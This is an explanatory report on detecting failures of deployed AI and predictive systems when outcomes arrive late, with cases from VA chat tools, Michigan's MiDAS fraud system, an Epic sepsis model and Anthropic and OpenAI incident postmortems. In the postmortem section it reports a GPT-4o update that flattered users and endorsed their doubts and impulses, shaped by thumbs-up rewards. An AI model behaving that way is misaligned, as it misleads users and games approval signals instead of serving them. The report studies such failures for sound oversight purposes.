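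The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a working reporting system, but nothing in it pointed to AI. Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The department's Office of Inspector General first warned of a risk to patients in January 2026, in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and published its full findings that June, in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

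The department's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year of medical errors and near misses. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. But staff were using the tools for clinical work. Of 135 prompts they had shared with colleagues in one internal application, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. An internal site for feedback and discussion about VA GPT received 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days, which VA OIG treated as a sign of the tools' popularity.

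Zero reports among 180,000 offers little reassurance, because staff could not reliably recognise and record AI's part in an incident. The form's list of causes had no entry for AI. The patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025, but the request had led to no formal decision. The centre's AI lead explained that a safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without mentioning the tool. The department also did not label records that staff had written with AI, so nobody could count the errors in them.

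Such errors were likely. VA OIG cites a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation. If left uncorrected, 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. At the time of the review, neither chat tool could search the web, so their knowledge was out of date. The department agreed to add a category for AI and to train staff to report such events, with a target date of April 2027.

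The benefits office would have the same difficulty if the only categories on its complaint form were "payment", "delay" and "staff conduct". A claimant complaining about a penalty for late reporting would tick "payment", and a search for complaints about the assistant would not find her complaint.

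## Failures that surface only in later outcomes

Some wrong answers leave no evidence until they lead to an outcome, such as a penalty that a claimant complains about. An outcome such as a refusal, a loan default or a successful appeal can be used to label the AI's answer as right or wrong, and it is usually stronger evidence than a bad rating or an override. But outcomes arrive late, many cases never produce one, and the AI's answer may have changed the outcome that would have tested it.

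### Why nobody can tell at the time

Sometimes a model's decision cannot be checked when it is made because the outcome is not yet known. When a model recommends a loan, for example, the applicant has had no chance to repay it or default. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and the arrival of its label (the known outcome) the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, because the bank learns of the fraud when customers report charges they did not make. In insurance it can last months or years. *Validation is not enough*, which followed four AI systems in clinical use, reports that outcomes in acute care were typically available within hours or days, while those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks.

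In other cases, someone else already holds the records that would show whether a decision was right. From October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. According to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), employers had reported wages by quarter, and the agency later found that some claimants had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed. A weekly payroll record would have settled such a case on the day of the decision.

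Other errors, such as the fraud score that runs too high for one district, show only across many cases. The same can be true of an omission. If the assistant leaves out that claimants must report in writing, most will write anyway, but those who telephone will be refused. Each refusal looks like the claimant's own mistake, and only the number of refusals suggests that the assistant is at fault.

### Labels that arrive late

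A fixed delay in receiving labels adds to the time an alarm needs. With 50 graded answers a day, the alarm for the outdated rule took about 18 days. If every label arrived 90 days after the answer, the same alarm would sound on day 108, after 10,800 answers with the old reporting period.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used a 20-step simulation to test an alarm that sounds when a classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, drops by more than 5%. When labels arrived immediately, the alarm sounded shortly after the decline began. It sounded several steps later when labels were a week late, and never when they were a month late. A month equalled 18 of the 20 steps, so the last result follows almost entirely from the length of the delay.

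Early figures can also be distorted when one outcome takes longer to confirm than another. Suppose the benefits office receives 5,000 claims in a month, of which 500 are fraudulent. As before, its fraud score marks 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. That is 400 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, so about 47% of the marked claims are fraudulent. Investigators can clear an honest claim quickly, but proving fraud takes months. After four weeks they have cleared 405 of the marked honest claims and proved fraud in 80 of the others. Only 16% of the closed cases are fraudulent, and a manager might conclude that the score had become much less accurate, even though its accuracy had not changed.

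Comparing claims of the same age avoids this mistake. If claims from earlier months also stood at 16% after four weeks, the figure is normal. A cruder solution is to wait until nearly all the labels have arrived. Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more to evaluate fraud models. A new failure can do a lot of damage in that time.

An organisation can also estimate the missing labels. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, replaced each missing label with the model's own probability, after calibrating it on the labels that had already arrived. They tested this on simulated data in which positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative ones took five. Over 200 runs, recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds) had an average error of −0.003 when calculated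 only from the labels that had arrived. Adding the estimates made it worse, with an average error of +0.055, because the early labels came mostly from negative cases and biased the calibration. In one run of a similar simulation, however, recall without the estimates was 0.859 when the true value was 0.711, so an organisation with only one stream of data cannot rely on the small average error.

### Labels for only some of the cases

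A lender sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees job performance only if it hires the candidate. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses these examples to explain selective labels, which exist for only one of the two possible decisions.

In the benefits office the selection is reversed, because investigators look only at the claims that the score flags. The table compares a month in which the score works normally with one in which it has begun to miss half of the fraud.

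| | Score working | Score failing |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 500 |
| Fraudulent claims marked and discovered | 400 | 250 |
| Fraudulent claims never discovered | 100 | 250 |
| Honest claims marked | 450 | 450 |
| Share of known fraud that the score caught | 100% | 100% |
| Share of marked claims that are fraudulent | 47% | 36% |

The office knows only about fraud that the score caught, so the score appears to catch all of it in both months. Precision falls from 47% to 36%, but it would fall just as far if the score worked as well as before and fraud had dropped from 10% to about 6.5% of claims.

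When labels come from approved cases, a model can look much worse than it is. Prati and de Faria simulated a lender that learns the outcome of every approved case but only some rejected ones. Recall calculated from the known outcomes was too low by 0.434 on average, because the record included every bad case the model had wrongly approved but lacked most of those it had correctly rejected.

Retraining a model only on the outcomes of people it accepted can make a bad model more confident. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. The model starts out accepting only the rarer kind, 10% of the population. Only their repayments enter the training data, so retraining pushes the model as far as its settings allow towards favouring them. With outcomes for everyone, the same training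 procedure would have produced a model that accepted all applicants. The distance between the two models is the largest possible.

Valdrighi and colleagues address this problem by calculating a worst case for the rejected applicants. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. If the lender knows nothing about the other 400, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 3% to 43%. If it has good reason to believe that 10–30% of the rejected applicants would default, the range narrows to 7–15%. In a simulated lending application, retraining with such worst cases performed almost as well as retraining with every label. The method depends on the lender's estimated range for rejected applicants being right, which data from accepted applicants alone cannot confirm.

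### Outcomes that the answer changes

A hospital may use a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and give those patients extra care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses this as an example of a prediction negated by the action it prompts. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and the extra care halves it. Twenty patients return instead of 40, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the retrained model will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. They may then no longer qualify for the extra care, and 40 in every 100 will return.

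*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model gets better at improving outcomes. A drop in measured accuracy can therefore mean either that the model has failed or that the care has worked.

A prediction can also bring about its own outcome. A lender that charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate may cause the default it predicted, and doctors who withdraw treatment from a patient with a poor prognosis may cause the death they expected. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients palliative radiotherapy. A model predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and the hospital treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But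 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

With invented survival rates and 100 patients in each group, the effect on the model's measured quality is as follows:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
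| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would record an improvement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting with two groups and one treatment, that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after its introduction has changed nothing and is useless for deciding on treatment.

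### Earlier outcomes as lead indicators

An intermediate outcome, such as a missed first instalment months before a loan default, comes after the answer and before the final result. Suppose 8% of borrowers miss a payment in the first three months. Half of them later default, compared with 4% of the others, so the lender can expect 7.7% of all loans to default. If early missed payments rise to 12%, the forecast rises to 9.5%, long before most of the defaults occur.

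The forecast is reliable only while the relationship between the two outcomes stays the same. Suppose the lender starts telephoning everyone who misses a payment, and the share of these borrowers who default drops from 50% to 30%. If 12% of borrowers miss a payment, the overall default rate is now 7.1%, which is lower than before even though the share missing a payment has risen by half.

The lender should validate an indicator on past loans whose final outcomes it knows, grouped by month. It can then check whether missed payments rose first in the months with many defaults, how much earlier they rose, and how often they rose without a later rise in defaults. A strong link between missed payments and default among individual borrowers is not enough, because a failing model might approve people who pay for a year and then stop. The lender also has to repeat the check as new final outcomes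 come in, because the link may change.

Solozobov tested indicators that need no outcomes, using about 590,000 online card transactions with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of three kinds of indicator detected every change that affected the inputs. When the inputs stayed the same but different transactions became fraudulent, the combination never detected the change. The label-free monitors described earlier have the same limit. An intermediate outcome can reveal such a change because it provides some information about what happened.

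Repeat contacts and rework are intermediate outcomes that many offices already record. A repeat contact is a second enquiry from the same person about the same matter, and rework is a case that staff have to reopen or correct. Both occur earlier than appeals and include people who would never complain formally. To use them, the office must link the second contact to the first answer, which is difficult if one came by telephone and the other through a website.

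Repeat contacts are best at revealing wrong answers whose effects appear quickly. If the assistant sends a claimant to a closed office, she will call again the same day, but if it wrongly tells her that she has 30 days, she has no reason to call until her refusal arrives.

### Random audits

Investigators can get the missing labels by auditing a random sample of the unmarked claims. In the month when the fraud score works, 100 of the 4,150 unmarked claims are fraudulent, so a sample of 200 should contain about five. After the score fails, it should contain about 12. An alarm set at ten or more fraudulent claims would sound falsely in about one month in 40, and would detect the failure in its first month about seven times in ten.

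This requires 200 investigations a month, nearly all of honest people, who may have to produce documents and wait longer for their money. Auditing a lender's rejected applicants costs more, because the lender has to make loans it expects to lose money on. If 30% of 100 such borrowers default and each default costs €4,000, the audit costs €120,000 before counting interest earned on the other loans. Valdrighi and colleagues give bail decisions as another example of selective labels. The equivalent audit there would mean releasing a random selection of people whom a judge considers dangerous.

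Auditors must also record each case's chance of selection so that an analyst can weight the results, as with the targeted grading of answers. In Prati and de Faria's simulated lending data, weighting reduced the average error in recall from −0.434 to −0.030. The results still varied widely between runs, with a typical error of 0.144, compared with 0.028 when they filled in the missing outcomes with calibrated probabilities. When the chance of an audit depended on the outcome, but the weights were calculated as if it depended only on the model's decision, estimated recall was 0.227 too high. This could happen if auditors picked cases that looked suspicious and recorded the selection as random.

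The calibrated probabilities also need some audits. Prati and de Faria note that nobody can validate the correction for rejected cases without any labels from those cases.

### Comparison groups and silent running

A random audit reveals outcomes that nobody would otherwise have seen, but it does not show what would have happened without the AI's answer. An organisation can estimate that only with a comparison group that it handles without the AI. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes the medical version, in which a hospital withholds a model's output for randomly chosen patients and measures the model's performance on them. The objection to this is ethical, because patients in the comparison group may be at greater risk once clinicians rely on the model and it has become part of standard care.

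Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases it takes to detect that predictions change outcomes. They propose assigning the predictions at random before training any model, and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If a share a₀ of one group and a₁ of the other has the outcome, a chi-square test needs roughly

N = χ² · ( 2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)² ) / ( 2(a₀ − a₁)² )

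cases in each group, where χ² is 3.84 for a 5% false-positive rate. The same formula applies to a comparison between people who were handled with and without an AI. Suppose 10% of claimants receive a penalty when caseworkers answer alone and 14% when they use the assistant. N is then about 510. For a difference between 10% and 11%, it is about 7,200.

These numbers are minimums. The formula puts the expected test result exactly at the threshold, so the test would detect the difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group has to be about twice as large. Very large differences can be detected with few cases. If 60% of claimants who asked the assistant reported late, compared with 15% of those who asked a caseworker who had the current law, the same formula gives about nine people in each group. The comparison only works if the caseworkers have the current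 law. If they look up the reporting period in the assistant's outdated library, both groups will report late and the comparison will show no difference.

Silent running avoids the ethical problem because the model produces scores without showing them to staff. The predictions cannot affect the outcomes, so a hospital can compare the two. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends silent running before launch to estimate accuracy and the number of alerts. Once staff act on the model's scores, the hospital has to evaluate the model and the staff's response together, ideally with random assignment.

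### Matching answers to outcomes

An organisation that keeps its AI system's answers can later match them to outcomes in other records. For each answer, the benefits office would have to store the question, the claimant's case number, the model version and the passages the retriever supplied. When refusals for late reporting rise, an analyst can look up what the system had told the refused claimants. Without the passages, she might find the wrong answers but not the outdated page that caused them.

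Matching costs less than an audit, but it requires keeping personal data for months or years, and another department may hold the outcome data. It also finds only associations, which may not be caused by the assistant's answers. For example, people who ask the assistant about reporting may know the rules less well than those who don't, and would then report late more often even if every answer were right.

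### Appeals and the Michigan fraud findings

An appeal produces a carefully considered label without extra work for the people who monitor the system. But few people appeal, and those who do are not typical. They have to learn of the decision in time, understand it, believe they can win and have the energy to try.

MiDAS, the automated decision system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, predated today's language models. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that in the appeals covered by a state audit, judges upheld 8% of the system's fraud findings and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. Michigan later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, so its case shows how much appeals can leave unresolved.

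The 92% reversal rate covers only the fraud findings that were appealed, so it is not the system's overall error rate, though Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) treated it as one. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, appeals had resolved just 4,955 of the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, while 62,784 had never gone to appeal. If 92% of the appealed findings were wrong, that makes about 4,560 errors. The overall error rate could then have been anywhere from 7%, if all the other findings were right, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

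The agency's review settled most of the question:

| Fraud findings | Cases | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Never appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Never appealed, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings never appealed | 62,784 | 70% |

The total comes from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, which counts 43,928 reversals. Earlier partial reviews gave very different figures. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings checked by then were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that 47.5% of the cases reviewed that year were reversed. Neither figure came from a random sample, so neither was a good estimate for all the cases.

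The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The system was therefore wrong mainly about intent, which payment records alone could hardly establish.

The sequence of events was as follows:

| Date | Months after onset | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 0 | The period of disputed fraud findings begins |
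| April 2015 | 18 | The backlog of appeals peaks at over 26,000 cases |
| August 2015 | 22 | Fully automatic fraud findings end |
| February 2016 | 28 | The state's Auditor General publishes the results of appeals |
| December 2016 | 38 | News outlets report the first state review |
| August 2017 | 46 | The agency completes its review |

People outside the agency recognised the failure before the auditor did. FOX 17 had reported for months on people accused without cause, and Deb Fragel, who helped claimants with their cases, said she had been telling the agency all along that its findings had no merit. The growing backlog was an earlier but ambiguous signal, since it included appeals unrelated to fraud and could also have grown because there were too few judges. The outcomes of fraud appeals were a more specific signal, but they had to be compared with the outcomes of other appeals, because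 judges sided with the agency in only 21% of those.

The agency partly caused the low number of appeals. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a second audit found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. According to Open Minds, poor notices in 2014 had prevented people from appealing in time. An organisation that sends unclear letters will therefore receive fewer appeals, and may take the small number as a sign that its decisions are sound.

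### Outcomes that nobody compared

The poor performance of one sepsis model took years to discover, even though the outcomes needed to check its predictions were available quickly. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and most patients who develop it in hospital do so within hours or days of arriving. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients for the risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Andrew Wong and others published an external validation in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises the results, reporting that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and found 33% of sepsis cases, and that 12% of its positive predictions were right.

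The failure began at installation, because nothing suggests that the model had worked well before and then declined. About three years passed between the model's release and the 2021 validation. Hospitals could have detected the failure earlier from their own records, which held both the scores and the diagnoses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) states that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them locally.

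The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor made it look better than it was, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A high score after the order counts as a correct prediction but gives the doctor little new information. Wong and colleagues therefore also tested the second version of the model, released in 2022, against the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis. On this test, its AUROC across four health systems was only slightly lower, at 0.80–0.90 rather than 0.82–0.92.

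The second version beat the first at every site, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to reach that detection rate ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Results for the first version had varied even more, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how well the model will work at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

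The comparison between the versions may have been biased, because staff saw the second version's alerts while the first ran silently. Early treatment prompted by those alerts could have prevented some of the sepsis cases that the second version had correctly predicted. The rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that this effect was small. In August 2025, four years after the critical validation, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

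Some failures surface late even though anyone could have seen them when the system gave its answer. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reportedly refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that cited nonexistent sources and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. An opinion article in the Observer contrasts this case with AI-assisted market research in which every number is correct but the survey reached the wrong customers. Checking the citations will not reveal that error, and the company may notice it only a year later, when the product fails to sell.

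### From an alarm to a new model

Once late outcomes have revealed a failure, replacing the model takes more time. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues measured how delays at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, affect the benefit of retraining. The bank's classifier decides whether to accept or refuse a transaction. Labels typically arrive after 10 days, and quality checks and manual validation delay the release of a new model by another 28 days.

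Researchers could not use a bank's production model, so they built a similar one and replayed about 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years. They tested some strategies that retrained the model at fixed intervals and others that retrained it when one of 15 drift detectors raised an alarm. In the realistic version of the test, each new model replaced the old one 38 days after the decision to retrain. The old model classified about 20,000 more transactions in that time.

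The study measured quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. The best strategy reached 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. This small gap matters because a difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 3,000 transactions, and retraining improved the model only slightly. Ignoring the delays overstated by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limited the decline.

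The delays also changed which detector was best, so a bank that chose one from tests without delays might choose badly. With the delays included, one detector that reacts to errors did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule with 136. On a public dataset of electricity prices, which change faster, no retraining strategy beat keeping the original model with the bank's delays applied, because each new model was out of date by the time it came into use.

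### The outdated rule in the office's own records

The benefits office can replace one page of its library in an afternoon, so most of the delay in correcting an outdated answer comes before the office detects the problem. Suppose 100 claimants receive the outdated answer each day, and 60 of them report their new job after the 10-day limit. About 35 days after the answer, the payments department refuses those 60 part of their benefit. One in 20 of them appeals, usually within a month, and a tribunal decides three months later.

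| Evidence | First appears | Outdated answers given by then |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals for late reporting | Day 35 | 3,500 |
| Appeals filed | Day 65 | 6,500 |
| Appeals decided | Day 155 | 15,500 |

If the office normally issues 20 refusals a day for late reporting, anyone who counts refusals by reason will immediately notice the jump to more than 80. The assistant may not be the cause, however, because a shorter reporting period makes more people late whether or not they used it. An analyst who matched the refusals to the assistant's logs would find that it had repeatedly answered "30 days". The office's own records have contained the correct answer since day 0, when the payments department began applying the 10-day rule.

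An appeal is less likely to reveal the assistant's error. The tribunal decides whether the claimant had a good reason for reporting late, and its decision will mention the wrong answer only if she kept a copy or remembers where it came from. By day 155, about 9,300 people have reported late or will do so because of an outdated answer. Nineteen in 20 will never appeal, and the office can find them only if it has kept a record of what the assistant told them.

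## From first sign to recognised failure

An organisation may have evidence of a failure for weeks before anyone there recognises it. Three accounts published by two AI suppliers give enough dates to show how long recognition can take. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, its programming assistant, worse in March and April 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses.

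### Seven failures and their dates

| Failure | Onset | First reports | Confirmation | Fix | Onset to first fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Between late August and 4 September | 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September | 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | Late August | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
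| Claude: likeliest token sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Late August | By 4 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5); 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 or 10 days |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | By 7 April | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | Not dated separately | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | Not dated separately | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |
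| ChatGPT: over-agreeable GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 25–27 April | 27 April | New instructions on 27 April; old version restored from 28 April | 3 days |

Anthropic did not date the complaints about each fault separately, so several entries are approximate.

In August 2025, users complained within days of the first fault, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company had the reports for about three of the four weeks before the first repair without recognising the failure.

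OpenAI recognised the failure of its ChatGPT update within three days. It finished releasing the update on the second day, and the update changed the general tone of ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4.

### Why the tests looked fine

Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers barely changes an average score. Suppose an evaluation puts 1,000 new questions to a live system that normally gets 80% right. About eight questions would go to the wrong servers. Even if the model failed all eight, the expected score would drop by only 0.64 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the measured score by about 1.3 points. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes the fault even harder to see.

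Some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because once one of their requests had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

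The three Claude Code changes passed their tests for different reasons. Anthropic's evaluations showed that the lower reasoning setting made the model slightly less capable, but the company judged that much faster answers were worth the small loss. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, which someone looking only at usage statistics could have mistaken for approval.

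The change of 26 March was meant to save money and time when someone resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic did not catch the bug in human or automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, or its own daily use. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

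The instruction of 16 April limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

At OpenAI, both the evaluations and a trial with a small number of users favoured an update to GPT-4o. The evaluations did not test for excessive agreement, and the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, so the trial partly measured what the training had encouraged. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway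 because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

In all three cases, people noticed problems that the scores had not shown. Anthropic says the Claude Code repairs were possible because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. But companies publish accounts like these when the complaints turn out to be right. Neither company reports how often complaints rose when there was no fault, so these cases cannot show how reliably a rise in complaints indicates one.

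### Overlapping causes and private conversations

Each of the 2025 faults had its own symptoms. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Another made the software occasionally drop the most probable next token, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. The complaints Anthropic received were contradictory, so they did not point to a single cause.

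A workaround had hidden the dropped-token fault. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after finding a related problem, and removed it on 26 August 2025, when it released new code that it believed had fixed the underlying cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in the software that translates the model's calculations into machine instructions. Organisations should therefore watch a repaired system as closely as a newly changed one.

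In 2026 the three changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, before two of them had happened. It later took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning. One clue was that some users complained of reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes this happened because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage.

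Privacy rules slowed the 2025 diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The restriction protects users, but it kept the engineers from examining many of the failed answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised the same conflict between protecting privacy and reviewing system logs. Test questions with invented personal details avoid part of the problem, because staff can read the answers freely. The benefits office could also let a few authorised people read real answers that caseworkers have flagged.

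### What Microsoft's incident records show

Large cloud companies record every incident, including those that never become public. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI with an equal number from other cloud services.

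| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident (in Microsoft's undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitors missed more incidents in generative AI than elsewhere, and a larger share of their reports were false alarms. Reports from people were more reliable, but these included only reports that had already entered the incident system, not every customer complaint.

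Most of these incidents did not involve misleading answers. In a smaller set of severe incidents that the researchers read closely, 49.8% involved slow or unavailable service, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid output, which includes faulty content filters as well as poor answers. Chen and colleagues give no separate percentage for how often users discover invalid output, but they write that it happens often, so 38.3% is probably too low for the failures that concern the benefits office.

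The difference is partly due to how new the generative AI services were. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The records end in February 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

Engineers also contained incidents faster when a monitor had reported them. An automatic report usually names the affected service and often links to a troubleshooting guide. Of the generative AI incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to move from one team to another. The incidents that monitors detect may also be simpler, so adding a monitor would not necessarily shorten the incidents that people now report by as much.

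The published research offers little help in choosing a better monitor. The review by Naveed and colleagues found 24 offline tests or user studies besides the nine evaluations in live production. These 24 can show that a monitor recognises known faults, but not how well it works when labels arrive late or several faults occur at once. The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were the websites of monitoring tools. Few evaluations measured whether monitoring improved staff decisions or results for customers.

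The review also found much more support for detecting a problem than for explaining it. Locating the faulty component was the most common difficulty, reported by 31 sources. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors by introducing faults on purpose and timing how long detection and diagnosis take. For example, the benefits office could put an outdated page into a test copy of its library and measure how long its staff take to notice the wrong answers and trace them to that page.

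### Setting the threshold by cost

One of Microsoft's monitors reports a serious incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within 60 minutes. Whether such a threshold strikes the right balance between delay and false alarms depends on what each of them costs:

yearly cost = a · F + n · d · D

Here, a is the number of false alarms a year, F is the cost of investigating one, n is the number of real failures a year, d is the delay in days, and D is the cost of each day of delay.

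In the benefits office, 100 claimants a day receive the outdated reporting period, and 60 of them report late as a result. Suppose each late report later takes staff two hours to put right, at €40 an hour. One day of delay then costs 60 · €80 = €4,800, without counting what the claimants lose. A false alarm takes 15 hours to investigate and costs €600. With 50 graded answers a day, graders who know the current law, and one failure of this kind a year, the choice looks like this:

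| False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Expected delay | Cost of delay | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | €600 | 18 days | €86,400 | €87,000 |
| One a month | €7,200 | 7 days | €33,600 | €40,800 |
| One a week | €31,200 | 3 days | €14,400 | €45,600 |

The threshold that gives one false alarm a month costs the least of the three. If such a failure happened only once in ten years, the yearly cost of delay would fall to a tenth, and the strictest threshold would cost the least, at about €9,200. The table does not account for people losing trust in alarms that are often false, which could make the real delay with weekly false alarms longer than three days.

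A report from a person needs a different threshold because it is often much cheaper to check. Suppose a caseworker writes that the reporting period has changed. Looking up the law takes ten minutes and costs about €7. If she is right, checking today rather than tomorrow saves at least €4,800, so checking is worthwhile even if only about one such report in 700 is correct. A vague complaint that the assistant has become worse costs more to investigate, so the office might reasonably wait for several before doing so.

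The same reasoning applies to the remark by OpenAI's testers. More testing would have delayed the update by a few days, while releasing it led to a rollback across the whole service. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the numerical results look good.

### An owner and a log of changes

Somebody has to receive the signal and be allowed to act on it. In one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, a participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. Naveed and colleagues found 30 sources that reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, but only ten that offered any help with these problems. They recommend that an organisation decide who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alarms, who may change its settings, and who coordinates when several teams are involved.

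In the benefits office, the team that runs the software may see the alarm, the legal department knows the rule, and another team edits the library. Any of them could assume that another is dealing with the problem. The office could make one person responsible for the assistant's answers, with a deputy for absences. That person needs authority to switch off answers on one topic without waiting for a meeting.

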